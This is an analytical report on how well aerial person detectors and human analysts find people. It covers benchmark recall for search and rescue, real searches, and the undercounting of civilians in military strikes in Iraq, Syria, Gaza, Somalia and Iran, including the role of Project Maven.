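Colour cameras do less well than thermal cameras under trees. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (2026) uses colour images to build a three-dimensional model of the forest and remove the foliage. On scenes from Bimber's group, this method found 34 people and raised 18 false alarms, while the thermal method had found 52 and raised two. The score leaves out people who stayed completely hidden in the model, so they do not count as misses. The ground-based lidar tested in *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) penetrated vegetation too poorly to detect objects reliably.

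Neither kind of camera can see someone buried under rubble, so rescuers use dogs, listening devices and radar. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, a NASA-developed radar that senses heartbeats helped rescuers find four men under debris in the town of Chautara. Microphones on drones might help too, but the drone's own noise makes people harder to hear. In the *DroneAudioset* recordings (Gupta, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the noise had between 1.8 and about 500,000 times the power of the sounds that would reveal a person.

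### Recall on search datasets

Researchers test aerial detectors mainly on two sets of photographs. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high up, and SARD shows actors playing injured or lost people from lower down. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran three detectors on both sets, then altered the images to imitate disaster conditions. The table gives the three detectors' range of recall at the strongest level of each alteration.

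| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Muddy flood water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Dim dusk | 0% | 0% |

The rain figures differ so much partly because the simulated streaks scale with image size, so they are much longer relative to the people in HERIDAL. The smoke and dust are also simulated, so the figures are better evidence that recall falls sharply than of how low it would be in a particular fire.

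Training on darkened images helped only with simulated darkness. At the darkest simulated setting, which the researchers had left out of training, recall rose from zero to between 6% and 19%. On 300 real night photographs, one detector found 4 of 759 people after retraining, compared with 2 before.

Even the clear-weather figures may be too high for a search in a new place. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* found that in one repackaged copy of HERIDAL, 66 of the 103 test images were also in the training set. The researchers removed the duplicates, tested the detector only on locations absent from its training data, and chose each threshold at a different location. The table shows results for YOLO11n, a small standard detector, beside two of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's results.

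| Test | Recall | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, new locations, YOLO11n | 45% | 0.87 |
| The same, with a larger model rechecking the 16 best candidates | 54% | 0.64 |
| Thermal drone images, new recordings, YOLO11n | 55% | 0.14 |
| SARD, clear, Faster R-CNN | 88% | 0.04 |
| SARD, sun glare, Faster R-CNN | 63% | 0.76 |

The researchers had set the HERIDAL thresholds to give 0.5 false alarms per image, so an operator in a new valley would have received more false alarms than planned. The larger model clearly improved recall, but the fall in false alarms could be due to chance. At two images a second, 0.64 false alarms per image is 77 a minute. The same rock can appear in many images, so there would be fewer separate alerts, but nobody has measured how many.

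Older results on HERIDAL are hard to use. Manzini and Murphy list detectors from 2018 onwards with recall between 54% and 95%, and note that researchers rarely stated their thresholds. One detector with 94% recall had 4% precision, or about 22 false alarms for each person found.

Detectors trained on aerial photographs often do badly below the treetops, though some do much better than others. *ForestPersons* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 96,482 labelled images of volunteers in forests, taken from the height at which a small drone would fly between trees. A detector trained on HERIDAL had an average precision of 71% on HERIDAL but 0.3% on the forest images. One trained on WiSARD, a set of colour and thermal photographs from wilderness search flights, scored 52% on WiSARD and 29% on the forest images. A detector trained on everyday photographs of people scored 67% on the forest images,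 and one trained on ForestPersons scored 93%. This last detector is probably the best choice for flights under trees. On images from an actual small drone it scored 88%, compared with 75% for the detector trained on WiSARD and 0% for the one trained on HERIDAL. On a separate set of 193 forest images with nobody in them, a model trained on ForestPersons raised 13 false alarms, or 0.07 per image.

Detectors also do worse when more of the person is hidden. For *NOMAD*, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) filmed 100 actors from 10 to 90 metres away and labelled how much of each body was visible. Three detectors that had not been trained on aerial images lost accuracy sharply as actors moved behind obstacles, even at 10 metres. In ForestPersons, detectors trained on forest images also scored higher when more of the person was visible. Both studies report average precision at each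 level of visibility, so a search team cannot use them to work out how many half-hidden people it would miss.

### Posture, clothing and age

Lost people are often exhausted or injured, so they may be lying down. Kim and colleagues trained ten detectors on standing people only, then on all postures. The table shows the average precision of two of them, averaged over strict and loose overlap requirements.

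| Detector and training images | Standing | Sitting | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standing people only | 58 | 47 | 42 |
| Faster R-CNN, all postures | 63 | 66 | 61 |
| YOLOv11, standing people only | 60 | 45 | 46 |
| YOLOv11, all postures | 66 | 66 | 65 |

Training on all postures also meant training on more images, which may explain the small gain for standing people. The gain for people lying down was 19 points in both detectors, which is too large for the extra images alone to explain. When trained only on standing people, Faster R-CNN often mistook tree trunks for people.

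*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* describes a small field test with worrying results for search planners. The researchers filmed one person staying still, first in ordinary earth-coloured clothes and then in a bright vest. They counted the person as covered if any of the software's 16 highest-scoring points fell on them, which is a looser test than requiring the software to report a person. In ordinary clothes, coverage was between 0% and 7.5% from heights of 60 to 117 metres. With the vest, the best version of YOLO11n reached 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90, but only 33% at 117.

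The test used one site and one person, and pose, height and cover changed along with clothing, so clothing may not explain all of the difference. But if the probability of detecting someone in dull clothes is 0.05, the team learns almost nothing from a search that finds no one, which lowers the 0.6 in the earlier example only to 0.59.

Search datasets make this problem easy to overlook. Manzini and Murphy point out that people in these datasets often wear bright, clean clothes and stand in the open, and some hold drone controllers. Real missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter. Volunteers in the Lacmus search project took a more realistic approach by asking rescuers how lost people look from above, and identified 24 common positions, according to Dataset Ninja.

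None of these tests reports recall by age. NOMAD excluded children, so its actors were 18 to 78 years old. It records each actor's age and clothing but breaks down results only by distance and visibility. The worked example's figure of 0.4 for a small child is therefore a guess. For posture, the tests report average precision but not recall, and the only evidence on clothing comes from the one field test.

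Teams can roughly measure their own probability of detection. They could ask ten volunteers in dull clothes to lie down in local terrain, then fly a normal search. If the search finds four, the probability of detection is about 0.4, with a range of roughly 0.17 to 0.69. A search that finds no one would then lower the probability that the missing person is in the area from 0.6 to between 0.32 and 0.55. That range is wide, but it is better than trusting a benchmark. Children could take part safely in a park, or the team could use child-sized dummies if it is not using thermal cameras.

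### Scoring whether the search found anyone

A rescuer needs only a loose box around a person, so researchers have proposed a score called SAR-APD that relaxes how closely a box must fit. Manzini and Murphy's detector found 84% of the people in the HERIDAL test images by the usual standard and 91% by SAR-APD, so nearly half of its apparent misses came from badly fitting boxes. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* instead counts a person as found if the centre of a box falls on or within 1.5 pixels of their true box, and does not count extra boxes on the same person as false alarms.

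Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the highest recall a detector can reach at any threshold, and the recall at which precision starts to fall steeply. They also suggest setting the threshold lower than usual. SSD, an older detector, could not match the recall of the best models even when every box it predicted was counted.

A detector's score for finding people also doesn't measure how well it finds clues, such as belongings. In the test of text queries described earlier, Kim and colleagues also scored the four detectors on belongings left in the forest. Average precision for these was 4% to 18% before training on forest images and 37% to 55% afterwards. Naming belongings in the query also changed how well some detectors found people. One scored 49% for people when the query named only people, and 56% to 59% when it also named a belonging. A team should therefore test the exact query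 it plans to use, and run a second query if time allows.

### Searches in which software took part

Fire and Rescue NSW (2026) reports that in June 2026 its crew used an AI-equipped drone to find two hikers who had not returned from a walk in Australia's Snowy Mountains. DroneXL (2026) argues that the software helped by watching the camera feeds faster and more patiently than people can, while people carried out the rescue.

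In Italy, software helped find the body of a hiker who had been missing on Monviso, a mountain in the Alps, for about ten months. According to Fox News, drones took more than 2,600 photographs of 183 hectares, and the software analysed them within hours, looking for unusual colours and shapes. It picked out the hiker's red helmet. A person detector might have missed the body, and the search might have failed if the helmet had been grey. Covering the same area with optical sectioning, at the pace of the 2021 experiments, would have taken about 240 flights.

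Cases like these are weak evidence about recall, because successful searches make the news and a detector's misses usually don't. The search for Patricia Wu-Murad is more informative about failures. Besides the person detector, Manzini and Murphy ran a program that flags unusual colours. The colour program left 5,234 images for people to check, and none contained anything worth passing on. Murphy and Manzini add that private drone teams had already examined their images by eye and with Loc8, a colour-matching program, and found no sign of her. This agreement between people and software adds little if dense trees hid the same ground from both.

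A 2025 search in Germany shows how an area can drop out of consideration. Police were looking for a murder suspect they presumed dead in the forest near the village of Weitefeld. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes how 160 volunteers spent almost five days reviewing 10,659 aircraft photographs and marked 405 suspicious objects. Police checked 238 of these on the ground without finding him. Three months later his body turned up about 200 metres beyond the end of the flight path, after heavy rain had washed it out of the underground water pipe where he had died. No reviewer or detector could have found him in those photographs, and the right response to finding nothing was to raise the estimated probability that he was outside the searched area.

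The same photographs allow a rough comparison between people and software. The researchers ran several programs that look for unusual colours or textures, and all performed poorly. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* reports that their precision was below 3.5%, or at least 27 false alarms for each correct detection. But the volunteers' marks served as the ground truth, so the programs got no credit for finding anything the volunteers had overlooked. The volunteers also had a colour program's output to help them.

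David Kovar of the US National Association for Search and Rescue told Axios (*Lost in the wild?*, 2025) that AI can process images faster and more accurately than people. The evidence for speed is good. For accuracy, there is more support for the claim that software helps reviewers than for the claim that it outperforms them. *Unusual-Object Detection in Color Video for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Thornton, 2010) describes an experiment in which people watching video of a simulated search found more of the relevant objects when software highlighted unusual ones, with no significant change in false detections. A fair test of whether AI is more accurate than people would have reviewers and a detector examine the same photographs of volunteers at known positions, with some of the volunteers lying still in dull clothes.

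## Evidence from estimates of civilians near military targets

A military planner who underestimates how many civilians are in a building may approve a strike that kills them, just as a search planner who underestimates the chance that someone is in a valley may withdraw the team too early. Armed forces therefore try to estimate beforehand how many civilians a strike would kill or injure, and they call the result a collateral damage estimate.

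In a December 2021 investigation for The New York Times, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Azmat Khan described how American forces made these estimates in the air war against the Islamic State group (ISIS). For strikes planned in advance, analysts studied when civilians used a place, which they call its pattern of life. A computer combined this with the population density, the kind of building and the weapon. If the estimate exceeded a set limit, the officer in charge was supposed to abandon the target. But commanders decided on most strikes within minutes or hours, and often relied on a quick look at live video instead.

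### What the law says about doubt

Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. It therefore treats attacking a civilian as a worse error than sparing a fighter. American rules have expressed a similar idea with terms such as "near certainty" and "reasonable certainty", without attaching numbers. If near certainty meant 95%, harming a civilian would count as 19 times as bad as sparing a fighter. If reasonable certainty meant 75%, it would count as three times as bad.

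Article 50 helps only people whom somebody has noticed, because an analyst who does not know a family is asleep indoors cannot have doubts about their status. Their protection comes from Article 57, which requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify their targets, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

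Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis in Just Security, explains that both accept a duty to take feasible precautions but leave the word "all" out of their definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the Protocol's wording binding on every state under customary law. In 2023 the Pentagon added a presumption of civilian status to its law of war manual.

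A strict limit on expected deaths protects people only if the estimate is right. The Dutch air force would carry out a strike against ISIS only if the expected number of civilian casualties was zero. In June 2015 it bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after American planners had changed the choice of weapons until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The planners had identified a shed as the nearest civilian concern. But displaced families were living in abandoned houses nearby, and explosives in the factory blew up. A military investigation found that as many as 70 civilians died.

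### What the Pentagon's records left out

The Times obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 of these and at 35 of them found both the exact impact area and survivors. The table compares their findings with the military's records.

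| | Share of cases in the records | Share of cases at the sites visited | Share of deaths and injuries at the sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces failed to detect civilians | A fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Forces mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% | Not given |

The shares of deaths and injuries add up to more than 100% because one strike can involve several errors.

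The difference between a fifth and 37% is less certain than it looks. If the 37% refers to the 35 cases, it represents 13 of them, and the true share for similar cases could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The reporters also could not choose sites at random, because they needed sites they could reach and survivors to interview. The three-quarters figure depends heavily on a few very deadly strikes. For example, American forces reported killing 85 fighters in 2016 in Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. The Times documented more than 120 dead villagers, while the military acknowledged between seven and 24.

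The gap for children is harder to dismiss. Children look small in aerial images and are often indoors. Before a 2015 strike in Ramadi, analysts reported a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Reviewers who later watched the same grainy footage on a large screen concluded that the object was a child, whom the strike had killed.

Most of the reasons for misses were simpler than poor image quality. Aerial cameras do not show people inside buildings, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shade market stalls. Some checks for civilians used as little as 11 seconds of video. Officers also misjudged how people behave. Some wrote that residents would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but residents told the Times that neighbours gathered in one house for safety. In Tokhar, about 200 people had sheltered in four houses every night for a month.

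Reviews after strikes had many of the same blind spots because they relied mainly on aerial video. Investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. After a strike in Mosul in January 2017 that killed 16 civilians, reviewers watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no civilians and rejected the report. The Pentagon accepted the deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries by the Times.

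About 37% of the credible reports came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or aid groups, and in those cases the military's death tolls roughly matched what others had found. In the remaining cases, the Times found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged.

Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, replied that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world" and that the military tries to learn from them. He said that ISIS fighters lived among civilians and used them as human shields, that threats often left little time, and that investigators could not always reach sites in hostile territory. He agreed that confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, was a real concern. These points explain some of the misses, but they explain less about why the Times also found frequent civilian deaths in strikes planned long in advance,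 or why reviewers so rarely interviewed witnesses.

### How ten residents become two

The errors in the Pentagon records came from people watching video. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, the Israeli army has often estimated the number of civilians in a house without looking at the house. Just Security and +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) describe the method. The army divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. Software estimates the number of active phones in each sector and compares phone use with its level before the war, which gives the share of residents who remain. The army then assumes that every house has emptied at the same rate:

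people in the house = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents who remain

If 20% of a sector's residents seem to remain, a house where ten people lived before the war is estimated to hold two people. The army marks such sectors "green".

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data online that appeared to come from the army's system for monitoring evacuation and that the army had apparently published by mistake. The data support the officers' account of the method. Human Rights Watch also said in *Gaza* (2024) that it could not document when and where the army used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other information. The evidence is therefore stronger for how the estimate works than for how many strikes depended on it.

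Several of the method's errors make the estimate too low. Phones disconnect when the power or the network fails, even if nobody leaves. If half of a sector's residents remain but an outage disconnects 60% of their phones, phone activity falls to 20% of its old level and the sector looks green. Young children and some elderly or disabled people have no phone, and they may also find it hardest to leave. The population figures in the leaked data matched a census taken about ten years earlier, before more than a quarter of Gaza's residents were born. If three of the ten people in a house are children under ten, a list based on that census contains only seven, and at 20% phone activity the estimate falls from 2 to 1.4.

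Families also tend to stay or leave together, so, as in the flooded district, an estimate of two can mean ten people at home. The way forces choose targets makes this worse. The sector's average describes a house picked at random, but forces bomb a house because they believe a particular person is in it. If that person is at home and the household moves together, the other nine are at home too. Even if everyone decides separately, the expected number is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8.

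Displaced relatives may also have moved in, which would put more people in the house than lived there before the war. The estimate could be too high if a family has already left a sector where most people stayed. The army might forgo a strike because of an overestimate, but an underestimate can lead it to kill a family.

In May 2025 a strike on a house in Khan Younis killed nine of the doctor Alaa al-Najjar's ten children, and her husband died of his injuries. The army said that it had targeted suspects and that the area had been evacuated. One of the intelligence officers told +972 that the army had marked as green the part of Khan Younis where he worked, when it "clearly wasn't". +972 also reported that the number of civilians killed at a school the army bombed was three times the number of people the army had estimated to be there. If that is right, the school held at least three times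 as many people as estimated, and presumably more, since some are likely to have survived.

The easiest test of the method is to add up its estimates for 100 houses and compare the total with the number of dead that hospitals and rescuers recorded there. This doesn't require knowing who survived, because if the deaths alone exceed the estimated number of occupants, the method undercounts. According to the officers, the army did not carry out such checks. Just Security says that the army rarely tried to count the civilians killed in a strike, although American and Israeli officers had warned that the method was inaccurate.

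Better estimates would not have prevented every death. +972 reports that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians in a house to reach one junior militant. Under that limit, a strike would be allowed whether the estimate was two or ten. But in a block where 100 people lived before the war, an estimate of 20 could allow a strike that the true number might have ruled out. +972's sources blame the policy more than the calculations for the deaths.

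### The legal argument

Just Security argues that the practice breaches the duty to take feasible precautions because the army did not gather information it could easily have had, since drones watch all of Gaza day and night, and because it ignored warnings and did not check the results afterwards. The article supports the first point with Israel's own precedents. After a 2002 assassination also killed 14 bystanders, an Israeli commission stressed the need for positive intelligence about civilians near a target. The law is less clear on the second point, because no treaty expressly requires a review after each attack. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told +972 that relying on imprecise statistics could violate the duty of precaution.

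Israel's likely defence, according to a Just Security article, is that nothing better was feasible early in the war, that a rough estimate is better than none, and that Hamas made precautions harder by operating among civilians. The article accepts that this may hold in some cases, even many. But the duty to take precautions applies to each strike, so the defence cannot justify a general practice of not checking for civilians. This objection seems stronger than the defence, at least for strikes on homes with no immediate threat. A drone could still have missed everybody indoors, so checking would have required watching who came and went for some time.

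The military has said little about the method itself. It did not answer detailed questions that Human Rights Watch sent in May 2024, and it had not replied to +972 when the magazine published its report. In response to a New York Times investigation in December 2024, it acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and said that its methods complied with the law.

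In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. The intelligence estimate had been 1,400, and German records later showed 245. Just Security cites this example in support of estimating civilian presence from phone activity. But the mathematicians wanted a total, and they could check it against the records after the war. An estimate from phone activity might be about right for a whole sector and still be wrong for nearly every house in it.

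### Project Maven in Somalia

The United States began using AI to detect objects in drone footage under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme started in 2017. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines these detections with other intelligence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, compared strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures.

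| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before, while the actual increase was 54. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to about 31 in 153, but chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

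The rules for strikes changed during the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who then led American special forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) reports Amnesty International's count of 34 strikes in the rest of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. If the two counts are comparable, about half of the strikes in the "before" column took place under the looser rules. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used more contractors.

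The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused deaths, and the investigation does not claim that it does. The investigation fairly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Outsiders cannot make a better comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures.

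Early versions of the software had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. It is unclear whether "accuracy" here means recall or precision, or whether the figures apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the software on drone footage from there.

Better detection would not necessarily have protected civilians. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi reports, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software's better recall led to an attack on three civilians, because detecting a vehicle does not establish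 who is inside.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in March that at least 168 people had died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. A UN mission later put the deaths at 157. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its compound. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016.

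In March it was not clear whether AI had played any part. The Pentagon opened an investigation that month, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* noted in July that the Pentagon had not released the results. The known findings come from officials who spoke to reporters. Bloomberg reported in September that the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American reports, says that analysts had noticed the school's change of use in 2019 but had recorded it in a system that was not linked to the main military database. It also says that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information, and that Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting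 flaws in the intelligence.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both statements could be true, and the question remains open while the inquiry is unpublished. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role, since the officials listed reliance on AI as one of several causes.

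The error was in the record of what the building was, and the software apparently passed it on. None of these accounts describes a detector that examined the school and missed the children. A more sensitive person detector might not have helped, because the roof would hide children in a classroom. But the 2018 satellite images already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, so someone comparing them with the database entry could have caught the mistake.

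The pace of the war left less time for such comparisons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Checking each of the first 1,000 targets for one hour would take 42 analysts working around the clock for a day. Planners had probably prepared many of those targets in advance, so the shortage of time does not fully explain Minab. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up.

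### Fewer people checking afterwards

The Pentagon has cut most of the staff whose job was to learn from such errors. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Turse's main source is an unreleased Pentagon report. The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

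An assistant that sorts reports faster could help nine people do more. But if it judges reports by comparing them with the military's strike logs and video, it will reject many of the same true reports that the human reviewers the Times studied did.

The public record on Somalia has shrunk too. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. Without official figures, Airwars could repeat its comparison for 2026 only from local reports.

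### Could software warn of civilians?

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, argues that the debate about AI in war neglects its protective uses. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski made the case in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). CNA summarised the underlying work a year later: its researchers examined more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years, sorted the causes into 12 pathways, and judged that AI could at least partly mitigate every one. Their proposals include software that would

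- warn operators when someone enters the area around a target,
- compare the images behind a collateral damage estimate with new ones taken just before the strike,
- notice that a camera has switched from the vehicle it was following to another one, and
- recognise protective symbols such as the red cross, which are easy to miss on the infrared sensors that forces often use.

In more than half of the credible cases in the Pentagon records, somebody entered the target area after the weapon had been fired. Operators can act on a warning if it comes early enough. Before one of the Mosul strikes, they had called off two attempts because civilians had come into view. In many other cases, civilians were visible in the footage but analysts missed them or did not mention them. These are the misses that software could most plausibly catch.

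The same records suggest that the benefit would be limited. People who walked into the area made up only 10% of the civilian casualties that the military acknowledged. At the sites the Times visited, forces had not detected most of the civilians who were killed or injured, often because they were inside. A camera's recall is close to zero for people under a roof, so the absence of an alert would be almost no evidence that a building is empty.

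Comparing old and new images might help more, because it does not depend on seeing anyone. Overhead images can show extra vehicles beside a house, or a football pitch inside what the database lists as a naval compound. Minab is therefore an argument for CNA's proposal as well as against relying on Maven, which some staff had assumed was already doing this kind of check.

CNA's evidence consists of an analysis of how past harm happened and techniques that work on other problems. It shows where an alert might help but not how many civilians an alert would save, and no published trial seems to measure that. The military could run such a trial on its own archive. The trial would need footage of strikes where investigators later established on the ground who was there, and of strikes that harmed no civilians. Researchers could then report how many civilians the software flagged in time and how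 often it raised a false alarm.

Even a good result would not show how forces would use the software. Lewis, who previously advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian casualties, told the Times that the military uses its new capabilities to make attacks it could not have made before, not to "buy down risk for civilians". The Pentagon does not specifically require tests of whether targeting software recognises aid workers, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article recommends pass-or-fail tests for protective emblems and a legal duty to disclose which algorithms contributed to an incident that harmed civilians. Such a test would need a stated recall, measured in dust, at night and through infrared sensors.
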